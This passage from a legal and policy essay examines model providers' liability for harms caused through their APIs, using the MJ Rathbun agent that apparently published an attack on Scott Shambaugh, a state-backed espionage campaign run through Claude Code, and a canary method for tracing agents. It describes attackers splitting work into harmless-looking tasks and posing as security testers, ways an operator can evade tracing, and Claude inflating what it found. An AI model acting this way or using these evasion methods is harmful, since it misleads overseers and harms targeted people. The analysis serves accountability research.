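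The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that people install on their own machines and connect to a model of their choice. Shambaugh reconstructed its activity from public records on GitHub, the site where it worked. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series on his blog, The Shamblog, he shows that the agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period.

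The operator came forward anonymously about a week later. Shambaugh, who describes the operator as unverifiable, writes on The Shamblog that the operator had switched between several providers' models "such that no one company had the full picture" of what the agent was doing. The incident database lists the model as unidentified. It is unclear from Shambaugh's summary whether the operator switched models to hide the full picture from the providers or for another reason, such as price.

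It is also uncertain whether the agent acted alone. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that it wrote the post without instructions, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that there was no agent and a person wrote it. The operator denied ordering the attack and described supervising the agent very little, with messages of five to ten words. One typical reply was "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack, the operator told it to "act more professional".

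The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality. The file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and urged it to hold strong opinions and not to back down, but it included a crudely worded rule against behaving badly. Shambaugh found no sign of a jailbreak. A provider that scanned for attempts to defeat its safeguards would have found nothing in this file, and the rest of the agent's work was fixing bugs in scientific software.

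Shambaugh was the first to know about the harm, except perhaps for the operator. The provider whose model wrote the post presumably received the material about him and returned a complaint of about 1,100 words. Even if its staff had read the draft, they might not have known whether the accusations were true or whether the agent would publish them. If a different company's model handled the publishing, the first provider had no way to find out whether the agent would publish the post.

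Shambaugh couldn't notify the provider either, because he didn't know which companies' models were involved. By contrast, the record labels knew to write to Cox, and Tiffany knew to write to eBay. Even a duty that begins only when a victim complains requires the victim to know where to complain.

Suspending one account would probably have achieved little, because the operator already had others. It wouldn't have taken the post down either. The operator could have stopped the agent at any time but kept it running for six days after the attack. GitHub could have removed the agent's account, but Shambaugh asked it not to, because he wanted a public record of what happened. He asked the operator to shut the agent down instead, and activity on the account then stopped.

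### The espionage campaign

In the third incident, the provider discovered the misuse on its own. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A few succeeded. Anthropic is highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group built its own system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which did 80 to 90% of the work. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

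The group hid its purpose by dividing the work into small tasks that looked harmless by themselves and by telling Claude that it was working for a genuine security firm on defensive tests. A reviewer who saw only one request might have let it through. The volume was harder to disguise, since at its peak the system made thousands of requests, often several per second.

Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out how far the operation extended. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

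That timetable would make it hard to say when Anthropic "knew". It suspected something on the first day and understood the operation by the tenth. Suppose a victim lost data on the sixth day through an account that Anthropic banned on the eighth. The victim would say that Anthropic had known about the campaign for almost a week, while Anthropic would say that it hadn't yet connected that account to the campaign. An investigator might also have good reason to leave a known account open for a few days to find the rest, and a strict version of the rule would punish that. Banning each account on discovery is safer legally, but it also alerts the group.

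The bans ended the use of those accounts, but they couldn't recover stolen data or keep the group from moving to another company's model. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) mentions a different attacker who combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. In a case like that, each provider's logs would cover only part of the operation.

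Those logs can also contain exaggerated claims. Claude sometimes made up login details or reported obtaining secret information that was actually public, so an employee reading the transcript could conclude that a theft had taken place when it hadn't.

This incident is the most favourable to monitoring of the three, but the account is a provider's own report of a success. Providers don't publish reports like this about misuse they fail to detect, so the case is poor evidence of how often monitoring works.

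### What the contract leaves in the logs

An investigation like Anthropic's requires old requests to read, and the provider's contracts largely determine how many there are.

Providers normally store API traffic for a limited time. In 2025, OpenAI kept requests and answers for up to 30 days to check them for abuse, and Google kept Gemini API traffic for 55 days. Anthropic generally deleted API traffic within 30 days, but could keep material for up to two years if its classifiers flagged it as a breach of its usage policy. Providers revise these periods and may set different ones for different services.

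A 30-day retention period is long enough for an incident that comes to light quickly. MJ Rathbun's operator came forward about a week after the attack, when a provider with that retention period would still have had the requests. If someone discovered a fraud after three months, the requests would probably be gone unless a filter had caught the account at the time. The retention period therefore works a little like a very short limitation period, although it removes the evidence and does not bar the claim.

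Some customers negotiate a zero-retention agreement, under which the provider doesn't store their requests or the model's answers after processing them. A hospital or law firm might want one because its prompts contain patients' notes or clients' secrets. OpenAI has required customers to apply for this and be approved.

Under a zero-retention agreement, a provider can still run an automated filter and refuse requests immediately, because it has to process the text to answer it. Under its 2025 zero-retention terms, Anthropic could also keep the filter's results. But these results are hard to interpret without the text. The records might show that a bank's account triggered the fraud filter forty times in one day, but the provider could not tell whether a criminal had got into the account or the bank was writing examples for a staff training course.

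Other agreements exempt a customer from human review. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, has let approved customers turn off both the storage of prompts for abuse monitoring and the employee review that goes with it. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, by contrast, the plaintiffs rely on what OpenAI's reviewers believed after reading the account. If a contract keeps reviewers away from an account, plaintiffs have no such belief to prove and would have to argue about what the company should have known.

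A plaintiff could argue that a provider that chose not to keep records should be treated as knowing whatever they would have shown. The provider would reply that it did so to protect patients or clients, for a customer it had checked. That is a good answer if the customer is a hospital, but a much weaker one if it is a new company whose agent telephones strangers and the provider asked only for a card number.

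A court can require a provider to keep more data than its contracts require. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in the *New York Times* litigation ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order didn't affect API customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI stored no logs for them. OpenAI's obligation under the order to keep new logs ended that September.

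The operator may have records even when the provider has none. FoloToy could have kept its own copies of the bear's conversations, and MJ Rathbun ran on a machine that its operator controlled. A provider could require operators to keep logs as a condition of zero retention so that somebody could check a complaint later, though this would help only with careless operators, not dishonest ones.

### Tracing an agent to its account

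The evidence was split between Shambaugh and the model providers. He could see what the agent did but not whose model it used, while each provider could see requests and an account but nothing connecting them to him. Evidence about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was split in the same way until Hugging Face's investigation was combined with OpenAI's.

*Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a way to close the gap. Chocron and colleagues borrow the idea of a canary, a distinctive piece of content that somebody plants in order to see where it turns up. It works in four steps:

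1. An authorised body, such as the police or a website's abuse team, plants the canary in something the agent will read. It might put an unusual reference number in a reply to a scam message.
2. It notes when the agent read the message and sends the canary to the model providers, with a narrow period to search.
3. Each provider searches the requests it received in that period.
4. A provider that finds a match can investigate, warn or suspend the account, or pass the details on through the proper legal process.

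The provider searches its own logs, so the authorised body doesn't see other customers' requests. Phone companies can trace a call back link by link because each one knows which company handed it the call. There is no such chain from an agent back to its provider, so the canary has to pass through the agent into the provider's logs.

An exact string works well if the operator isn't trying to hide. In the tests, the researchers recovered every code that reached the model. Some codes didn't reach it because agents often strip down or summarise a web page before sending it to the model. Visible text survived better than hidden data, and even when a language model did the summarising, codes in the best placements got through more than 60% of the time.

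An operator who is trying to hide can remove the string by rewriting every incoming message. For these cases, the researchers use properties of the content that are harder to remove, such as a caller's mood and way of speaking, or the purpose and layout of a web page. Many callers are angry, for example, so a single property isn't enough to identify anyone. The authorised body therefore draws a secret set of *k* properties from a longer list of *n*, works them all into the content, and asks providers to look for sessions that contain at least *m* of them.

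The tests on conversations used a list of 30 properties, which allows 142,506 possible secret sets of five. A match required three of the five, so an operator who knew the whole list but not the secret set would have to remove 28 of the 30 properties to be certain of avoiding a match.

The results for sets of five varied a lot between the three settings. The first three columns of figures give the share of marked sessions the search found, and the last gives the share of unmarked sessions it matched by mistake.

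| Setting | No evasion | Everything reworded | Known properties rewritten | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

General rewording had little effect on how well the search detected web pages and hacking exercises, but it reduced detection of conversations more. An operator who knew the list of properties and rewrote each one evaded detection four times out of five in conversations. Using more properties helps. With nine, the search still found 84.7% of conversations after targeted rewriting, although that figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table.

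Evasion also makes the agent worse at its job. The rewriting in the nine-property test removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers from messages, and more than doubled their length. In a separate test with exact strings, the hacking agent normally solved 46% of its exercises, but only 9% when a filter searched its input for canaries. An operator could instead discard any session with suspiciously many of the listed properties. When the sessions were conversations, this meant discarding 84% of the ordinary ones, which would make most scams unworkable.

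The false matches are a more serious problem for a legal duty. Suppose 100,000 conversations were under way during the search period. At the 1.5% rate in the table, the provider would get about 1,500 innocent matches along with the guilty one. A stricter search, requiring six of the nine properties, cuts the rate to 0.2%, or about 200 innocent matches, but misses roughly a fifth of marked conversations. A second search with a new canary would narrow the list further, though perhaps by less than if the two searches were independent, since a long and varied conversation is likely to match by accident both times.

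Chocron and colleagues therefore describe the result as a ranked list of candidates for people to review. A provider with a list of 200 accounts knows more than it did before, but has no specific knowledge about any of them. Finding an exact reference number in one account's requests comes much closer to specific knowledge, and could reasonably trigger a duty to investigate.

The figures warrant caution, partly because the researchers didn't search a commercial provider's logs. A small language model generated the conversations, the web pages came from a public archive, and the hacking agent worked through fifteen exercises that the team had written. The false-match rate for hacking is based on only 150 unmarked sessions. In two of the settings, the marked examples were also longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more text and may have inflated the results.

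The method assumes that providers keep a log linking each request to an account, at least temporarily. A zero-retention agreement could defeat it, unless the provider held the text briefly for searches of this kind. It doesn't work on agents that run an open-weight model on the operator's own computer, and it can't trace an agent that has finished its work and stopped reading. It also identifies only the account, so if that belongs to a software firm with thousands of customers, somebody still has to ask the firm which customer was using the agent.

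This method would have suited Shambaugh's case quite well. MJ Rathbun checked GitHub regularly for replies, so GitHub could have put a reference number in a comment and asked the main providers to search for it. Using several providers wouldn't have protected the operator, because one of them must have run the model that read the comment, unless the operator ran that model privately. But GitHub would have had to make the request, because the method doesn't let victims apply directly. Model providers also wouldn't have had to answer, since no rule like the FCC's traceback rules applies to them.

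### Counting the harms that nobody stopped

Three incidents are too few to show how often a provider, or anyone else, stops a harmful AI system. Perez coded 1,213 cases from the AI Incident Database and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. He fixed the coding rules in advance, and two language models applied them separately. For each case, they recorded whether anyone had stopped the system and, if so, who. If nobody had, they recorded whether a stop had been feasible and what had been missing.

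Fixing the rules beforehand is a strength because it kept Perez from adjusting the categories to suit his theory once he had seen the results. Using two models from different laboratories also catches some mistakes, since both are unlikely to make the same random slip. It is less useful against errors that come from shared training, because language models learn from much of the same text and may share assumptions about what a company could have done. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two engineers who know how the system worked.

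The sources also make it hard to tell whether an agent was stopped. People usually report an incident when the harm becomes news, and the stop may come later or never get reported, so "no stop" sometimes means only that no report mentioned one. The first accounts of Shambaugh's case described an unidentified operator and an agent that was still active, but later ones reported that the operator had come forward and the agent had gone quiet. Early reports on FoloToy described a suspension, but two weeks later the bear was back on sale with a newer OpenAI model.

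Judging what was missing is even harder, because it concerns something that didn't happen. Perez finds that agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity for a stop. This is plausible, since stopping an agent at one point can leave it running elsewhere, and a capable agent may work around the attempt. MJ Rathbun fits this description, at least from the point of view of any single provider. Perez's proposed remedy includes a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop.

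Perez's findings on missing stops divide mainly between problems of authority and problems of capacity, and Kumma has no obvious place in either group. OpenAI's contract gave it the authority to suspend FoloToy, and it had the technical means, as it showed the day after the report came out. Until then, it apparently lacked the information to know that it should act. Perez's broader theory does cover this case, since it includes the evidence that should trigger a stop and the question of whose knowledge counts.

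In another of his examples, bystanders had everything they needed to help. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Passengers went by for more than twenty minutes. A few briefly tried to help, but none pressed the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use. The man died ten days later.

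## What the rule does to monitoring

Model providers decide how closely to watch their customers. If a provider is liable only for harms it knew about, anything its filters and reviewers find can become evidence against it, so it may be safest to find out as little as possible. US courts ran into this problem in the 1990s, in cases involving the first commercial online services.

### CompuServe and Prodigy

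CompuServe gave its subscribers access to Rumorville, a newsletter about broadcast journalism that an outside firm wrote and uploaded. Cubby, a competitor of the newsletter, sued CompuServe for defamation over items in it. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York compared CompuServe to a bookshop, which can't check every book it stocks. According to the case-summary site Internet Library, CompuServe could be liable only if it "knew or had reason to know" of the defamatory statements. Cubby had no evidence of either, so CompuServe won.

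Its rival Prodigy advertised itself as a family service. It published content guidelines, ran software that screened posts for offensive language, and used "Board Leaders" to enforce the guidelines. In 1994, an anonymous user of its Money Talk board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, and the brokerage sued Prodigy. According to Internet Library, a New York state court held in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) that this editorial control made Prodigy a publisher, even though the control didn't cover every message. Prodigy was therefore answerable for posts that nobody there had read.

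After the two rulings, the knowledge test protected a service that moderated nothing, while a service that moderated imperfectly could lose that protection. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which says that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Another clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

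That left open whether a service could still be liable, as a bookshop can be, for a post it knew about. Internet Library explains that a federal court in Virginia held in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) that it could not, because distributing a statement is a form of publishing it. The appeals court agreed, reasoning that if knowledge created liability, a service that investigated and screened posts would only learn of more posts that were defamatory and give plaintiffs a stronger case.

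Section 230 thus fixed the incentive by making knowledge irrelevant to liability, but this hurt people like Kenneth Zeran, who had repeatedly told AOL about the posts that were ruining his life. It also may not protect model providers, because it covers information from "another information content provider", and a model's answers come from the provider's own servers. A model provider that monitors its customers could therefore be exposed to liability for doing so, as Prodigy was, without the protection Congress created in response to Prodigy's case.

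### When it pays to find out

In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, examined the same problem for accidents in general. He asked when the threat of liability leads people to find out how dangerous their activities are.

*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) sets out the standard model. A company spends *x* on precautions. The probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises, and an accident causes damage *d*. The expected total cost is *x* + *p*(*x*)*d*, and the best level of care minimizes this sum. A company that doesn't know whether its activity causes large or small damage has to choose a level of care that suits the average, which is too much for safe activities and too little for dangerous ones. Information is worth whatever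 the company saves by matching its care to the actual risk, but only if it arrives before the company decides. Similarly, a model provider that can't tell a recipe app from a robocall operation has to apply the same checks to both.

Shavell found that strict liability gives a company the right incentive to learn about its risks. Because the company pays for all the harm it causes, better information saves it as much as it saves society. Under negligence, the incentive depends on the details of the rule, such as whether a court judges only the precautions the company took or also its decision to stay ignorant. In a separate article that year, Shavell and Louis Kaplow argued that negligence can even lead companies to investigate too much. If a company learns what the law requires and complies, it avoids paying for the accidents that still happen, so the information is worth more to the company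 than to society.

An actual-knowledge rule gives a much weaker incentive than either, because it ties the duty to what the company happens to know.

The model assumes that only the injurer's care affects the risk, but an operator can often prevent an agent's mistake more easily than the API provider can. Bajtelsmit and Thistle also show that insurance can weaken a company's incentive to find out how risky it is. A company that doesn't know its risk can buy cover at an average price, but one that investigates may discover that it belongs in a group that is charged more.

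### An invented example

Some made-up figures show how large the difference between the rules can be. Suppose that misuse by a provider's customers causes an average of $100 of harm per account each year, and that monitoring costs $20 per account and prevents 80% of the harm. The total cost to everybody is $100 per account without monitoring and $40 with it, made up of $20 for monitoring and $20 for the remaining harm. The provider should therefore monitor, but whether it has a financial reason to do so depends on which of these costs it has to pay.

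| Rule | Provider's cost if it doesn't look | Provider's cost if it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | $0 | $20 |
| Should have known | $100 | $20 |
| Strict liability | $100 | $40 |

Under the actual-knowledge rule, a provider that doesn't monitor knows of no harm and so pays for none. If it monitors and stops everything it finds, it has spent $20 without reducing its liability. Under a should-have-known rule, a provider that didn't monitor pays for the harm, while one that monitored reasonably owes nothing for what it missed. Even if a court awarded only the $80 of harm that monitoring would have prevented, monitoring would still be far cheaper. Under strict liability, the provider pays for the harm it misses as well as for the monitoring.

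The $20 in the first row is also optimistic, because it assumes the provider correctly handles all the harm it detects. If it mishandled a quarter of that harm, it would owe another $20, and monitoring would cost it $40 a year, compared with nothing if it didn't monitor. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of roughly this kind of mishandling, finding a dangerous user and then doing too little.

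A should-have-known rule can fail to encourage monitoring that is worth its cost. Suppose another $5 of monitoring would prevent half of the remaining $20 of harm. A strictly liable provider would pay for it to avoid $10 in liability, but a provider that had already met the legal standard would have no financial reason to, unless it expected courts to raise the standard.

### Harmless accounts

The example so far assumes that monitoring never flags a harmless account. Suppose the provider has 1,000,000 accounts, and 100 of them cause all the harm, at $1 million each. The filter catches 80 of these dangerous accounts. If it has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 harmless accounts, so only about 7% of the flagged accounts are dangerous.

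If wrongful cut-offs cost nothing, monitoring prevents $80 million of harm a year at a cost of $20 million, for a net gain of $60 million. The gain disappears if each wrongful cut-off costs $60,000. A hobbyist would lose much less than that, but a software firm whose product stopped working for all its customers could lose that much in days.

Human review would help a great deal. If reviewers cleared 90% of the false flags without clearing any true ones, each remaining wrongful cut-off would have to cost $600,000 to cancel the gain, ignoring the reviewers' pay. But review also creates the best evidence of actual knowledge, because a plaintiff can point to an employee who read the transcript.

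The provider doesn't bear most of the loss from a wrongful cut-off, because it loses only the customer's fees and its contract probably protects it from claims for the rest. The expected harm from a flagged account averages about $74,000. If flagging an account makes the provider liable for what the account does next, the provider will want to close any flagged account that earns it less than that, and it has little reason to spend time checking whether the flag was right. A knowledge-based rule can therefore lead a provider to monitor too little and to close flagged accounts too readily.

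### Copyright takedowns

The notice-and-takedown system in US copyright law gives search engines a reason to remove too many links. A search engine can lose its safe harbour if it ignores a valid notice, but it usually loses almost nothing by removing a lawful link.

In *The rise of the robo notice* (2015), Karaganis and Urban examined a representative sample of about 1,800 takedown requests from the 108 million that Google Search received over six months in 2013. They published the full results with Brianna Schofield as *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). About 28% of the requests were of questionable validity, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*, and Google was acting on 97.5% of all requests. If that rate applied to the sample, Google must have granted at least nine in ten of the questionable requests, even if every request it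 refused was questionable.

A "questionable" request was not necessarily wrong, however, because the category includes requests that described the work badly or were sent despite a possible fair-use defence. In roughly one request in 25, the link plainly didn't lead to the work in the complaint.

Joe Karaganis told TorrentFreak that people who send notices make even more mistakes on average than software does. He thinks automation is a problem because the volume of notices makes meaningful human review difficult or impossible. An earlier study by Urban and Laura Quilter found only 734 notices to Google over about three and a half years from March 2002, according to CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, which is few enough for someone to read them all.

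*Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, a blog post from Nova Southeastern University, argues that the study doesn't support the common claim that nearly 30% of all takedown requests are faulty, because its sample came from a database of notices sent mostly to Google. Stanford CIS (2021), in a list of studies on over-removal, notes that many of the researchers had a particular interest in protecting free expression. There is much less research on companies that fail to remove illegal material after a proper notice, so over-removal may look like the bigger problem partly because more people have studied it.

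YouTube reported that its Content ID system, which automatically compares uploads with rightsholders' files, made more than 722 million copyright claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed about 0.5% of them and won 60% of the disputes, so at least 2.2 million claims failed. The number of mistaken claims is probably higher, since many people don't bother to dispute them.

### Banks that cry wolf

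US banks have to monitor their customers and report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. The government can fine a bank for failing to report, but federal law protects the bank from customers' suits over the reports it files. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled how banks respond to these fines. The government can't investigate everyone, so it uses the banks' reports to choose its targets. As the fine for missing a money launderer rises, banks report transactions that look less and less suspicious. More reports can then give the government less information, and a bank that reported every transaction would give it none.

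US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, 19 institutions said they had reviewed about 16 million automated alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports. Among the institutions that tracked follow-up, a median of 4% of reports led to an inquiry from law enforcement. That figure probably understates the reports' value, because banks have an interest in showing that their reports are useless and investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank.

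The best evidence against Takáts's prediction comes from Italy. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used confidential data about on-site inspections and the number and quality of reports each bank filed. It compared the change in reporting at inspected banks with the change at other banks over the same period, which helps separate the effect of an inspection from a general trend. Inspected banks filed more reports afterwards, especially if the authorities then took some kind of action, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports.

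The two results are compatible because Takáts is concerned with excessive fines for missing a launderer, while the Italian authorities visited banks and examined how they worked. If the Italian finding holds elsewhere, pressure on a company to monitor properly need not produce many useless reports. But that kind of pressure requires inspectors, and no agency inspects model providers' misuse monitoring the way bank supervisors inspect banks.

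### Reporting child abuse without a duty to search

US law on child sexual abuse material comes very close to a pure actual-knowledge rule. Under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, an online company that has "actual knowledge" of an apparent violation must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs the tipline and makes the reports available to police. A large company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that. But under subsection (f), nothing in the section requires a company to monitor its customers or search for such material.

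Few companies report anything. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025. More than 2,000 companies had registered to make reports, but just over 300 made any, and five made more than 75% of them. NCMEC also offers companies a free list of hashes, digital fingerprints that let software recognise known images, but only 78 companies had chosen to use it by the end of 2025. These figures are what one would expect if most companies preferred not to look, but they don't prove it. Some companies may store few images or use another list, and others may have had nothing to report.

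The U.S. Congress's *REPORT Act* (2024) extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement without adding a duty to search. Reports of child sex trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). This twelvefold rise suggests that companies had known about many such cases and hadn't reported them, though crime and monitoring may both have increased too. An actual-knowledge duty can evidently make companies report what they know, even if it gives them no reason to learn more.

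AI companies also show the opposite problem. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* reports that the organization received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and NCMEC says Amazon's reports contained no information anyone could act on.

*Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, explains that Amazon was scanning the data it used to train its models for matches with known abuse images. It reported every match and ticked the "Generative AI" box on NCMEC's form. None of its 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025 concerned an AI-generated image, but for six months journalists and legislators took them as evidence of a flood of such images. The reports included neither the file nor its hash. An Amazon spokesperson said the company had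 intentionally set "an over-inclusive threshold", which produced "a high percentage of false positives".

Amazon told Engadget it had used a separate reporting channel so that these reports wouldn't dilute its others. It also said the data came from third parties, so it didn't have the details investigators needed. Other large technology companies that scanned their training data gave NCMEC more detail about where the material came from, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Finds Child Sex Abuse Material*. NCMEC says Amazon's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

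The episode looks a lot like Takáts's model. The statute punishes a company for not reporting but lets it decide what information a report includes, and false alarms use up investigators' time, as The Washington Times (2026) points out. But fear of fines can't be the whole explanation. The fine applies only to knowing and wilful failures, so Amazon could have checked its matches before reporting them without much legal risk. Amazon also had no legal duty to scan its training data, so it is a poor example of a company that chose ignorance.

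Other AI companies are also reporting more. OpenAI made 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025 and 69% more in the first half of 2026. These totals include supplementary reports and several reports about the same user or image, so they are not counts of offenders. More than half of the reports from both Character Technologies and xAI in 2025 lacked enough information to show where the offence took place. NCMEC says xAI has since improved as well.

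### Reasons to look anyway

The wilful blindness doctrine eases the worry about an actual-knowledge rule by punishing deliberate ignorance, but it applies only if the company thinks the fact is highly probable. In the invented example, one account in 10,000 is dangerous, so a provider that has never looked has no reason to think any particular account is probably dangerous. Even after the filter flags an account, the chance that it is dangerous is only about 7%. A provider could therefore decline to build a filter, or perhaps even leave its flags unread, without meeting the doctrine's test for any one account.

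A stronger reply is that providers already monitor heavily without being required to. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 690,000 in the first half of 2025. Providers want to catch stolen keys, unpaid bills and competitors copying their models, and they don't want to be publicly linked to a massacre. In the invented example, a provider under an actual-knowledge rule would choose to monitor if misuse cost it more than $25 per account a year in lost business, because preventing 80% of that loss would cover the $20 cost of monitoring.

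These motives aren't always strongest where the harm to others is greatest. Cox cut off far more subscribers for not paying than for infringing. Reputation matters most when the public can connect a harm to a provider, as it could when OpenAI's model powered a teddy bear. Nobody has publicly identified the model behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, so its provider suffered no embarrassment. A provider guided by its own interests may watch its chat app closely and its resellers' traffic much less.

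Anthropic's figures also suggest how voluntary monitoring can go wrong. In the first half of 2025, about 3% of appeals against its bans succeeded, and a year later about 11% did (42,000 of 398,000). The filters may have become less accurate as the number of bans rose, or Anthropic may have become more willing to admit mistakes. Successful appeals amount to only 0.4% of the bans, but neither this share nor the success rate of appeals measures the error rate, since most banned users never appealed. Some of them will have been running fake accounts in bulk, and others may have opened an account with another company instead.

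Even accurate monitoring reduces privacy. The filter in the example scans the traffic of a million accounts to find 80 dangerous ones, and reviewers then read the transcripts of about 1,000 innocent customers. Transcripts of API traffic may contain the secrets of the operator's clients, who may not know which provider handles their data. If the average loss of privacy were worth more than $60 per account a year, monitoring would do more harm than good even if it never led to a wrongful cut-off. Nobody can reliably price that loss, but hospitals and law firms that negotiate zero-retention agreements clearly take it seriously.

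Congress had privacy in mind when it declined to require searches for child abuse material, and subsection (f) is headed "Protection of Privacy". The Constitution gives another reason for caution, because the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by companies acting on their own initiative. If a statute forced companies to search their customers' messages and report what they found to the police, defendants could argue that the companies were acting as government agents and that courts should exclude the evidence. A fraudster could make the same argument if the law required a model provider to search its logs for crimes.

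### How much of this applies to an API

API providers also have an incentive not to monitor, and it is probably stronger than for companies with well-known consumer products, because the public sees the operator's name and not the provider's. The published evidence on monitoring mostly concerns those consumer products. Anthropic, for example, says that it scans for child abuse images on its "first-party services", meaning its own products, so outsiders learn little about how it handles requests from other companies' agents.

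The detection rates don't carry over well. Hash matching works because NCMEC has a list of more than 12 million known files, each checked at least three times by its analysts. Even so, Amazon's use of this kind of matching produced a high percentage of false positives. There is no such list of fraudulent invoices or stalking campaigns, and an agent's request to send 500 emails looks much the same whether the emails are invitations or scams. Of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent NCMEC in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matches and only 193 concerned grooming, trafficking, imminent danger to a child and similar conduct. Such conduct may be rarer than uploads of known images, but it is surely harder to detect, and most of the harm a downstream agent can do comes from conduct.

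The takedown figures are a weak guide to error rates, because an outsider's notice names a particular link, and a model provider would seldom receive anything so specific. But providers would also tend to comply when a wrongful removal hurts them less than a missed one. The harm to the customer could be far greater than in copyright, where a site that loses one search result still has its others. An operator that loses its API key may have ten thousand customers whose software stops working.

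An API provider can refuse one step of a job and leave the account open, an option that banks and search engines mostly lack. A wrongly refused request might delay an operator by a few minutes, a loss far below the $60,000 at which the gains in the example disappear. Providers can therefore tolerate many more false positives in a filter that refuses single requests than in one that closes accounts. But if a court treats each refusal as proof that the provider knew it had a dangerous customer, the provider will have a reason to close the account as well, or to stop recording its refusals.

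## Statutes and proposals that set the duty differently

Courts usually apply the knowledge-and-ability rule after the harm, without a fixed standard for what counts as notice or how fast a provider has to respond. Legislators can set both in advance. Some statutes still impose a duty only once a company knows about a particular wrong, but they define more precisely when it counts as knowing. Others impose duties before anyone has complained about a customer.

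A hypothetical fraud makes the laws easier to compare. An operator poses as a debt-collection firm and runs an agent on a provider's model through the API. From 1 March, the agent emails strangers in Germany and California about tax they supposedly owe and attaches a forged letter from the tax office. Ten people a day pay $2,000 each. Unusually, the operator's website names the model it uses, so victims know where to complain. On 8 March, a victim in Munich sends the provider the emails and the operator's name. On 12 March, a Californian bank complains about the same operator. The provider does nothing, and by the time the fraud ends on 30 March, 300 people have lost a total of $600,000.

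### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. Article 6 protects a host from liability for illegal material that its customers store, as long as the host doesn't know about the material or acts "expeditiously" to remove it once it does. In a claim for damages, awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent counts as knowledge. The rule resembles the DMCA safe harbour but covers all illegal content, not only copyright infringement. Under the Act's recitals, a host doesn't lose protection just because it knows in general that its service stores illegal material. A host that loses protection isn't automatically liable, because the claimant still has to win under national law.

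Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars member states from imposing a general duty to monitor. Under Article 7, a host doesn't lose its immunity just because it voluntarily searches for illegal content in good faith and with care. This avoids the problem Prodigy had in the 1990s, when moderating its message boards exposed it to liability as a publisher. Article 7 protects a host whose search misses illegal content, but anything the search finds can still count as knowledge, so a host that leaves it up can still lose its immunity.

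Article 16 makes it easier to establish when a host knew. Every host must offer an electronic form for reporting illegal content. A proper notice explains why the content is illegal, gives its exact location, such as a web address, and usually includes the sender's name and email address and a statement of good faith. A host that receives such a notice is treated as knowing about the content if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The host must then make a timely decision and tell the sender the outcome. The Act sets no limit in hours for "timely" or "expeditiously".

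Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to a duty to warn. A host must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities when it learns of information raising a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. This threshold is well below OpenAI's standard of "imminent and credible" risk, and the host doesn't need to know who the target is. The Canadian government has considered a reporting duty for AI companies since the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and it would have to choose between similar thresholds. A suspicion standard might have covered the account OpenAI closed in June 2025, but it could also lead companies to report many harmless users to the police, such as people writing crime novels.

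### Whether an API provider is a host

The DSA defines hosting as storing information that a customer provides, at the customer's request. An ordinary API request doesn't fit that definition well. The customer supplies the prompt but wants an answer rather than storage, and the provider keeps any copy mostly for its own purposes. The answer comes from the provider's model, not from the customer. A provider is therefore probably not a host for what its model writes, so it would have neither the immunity in Article 6 nor the duties in Articles 16 and 18.

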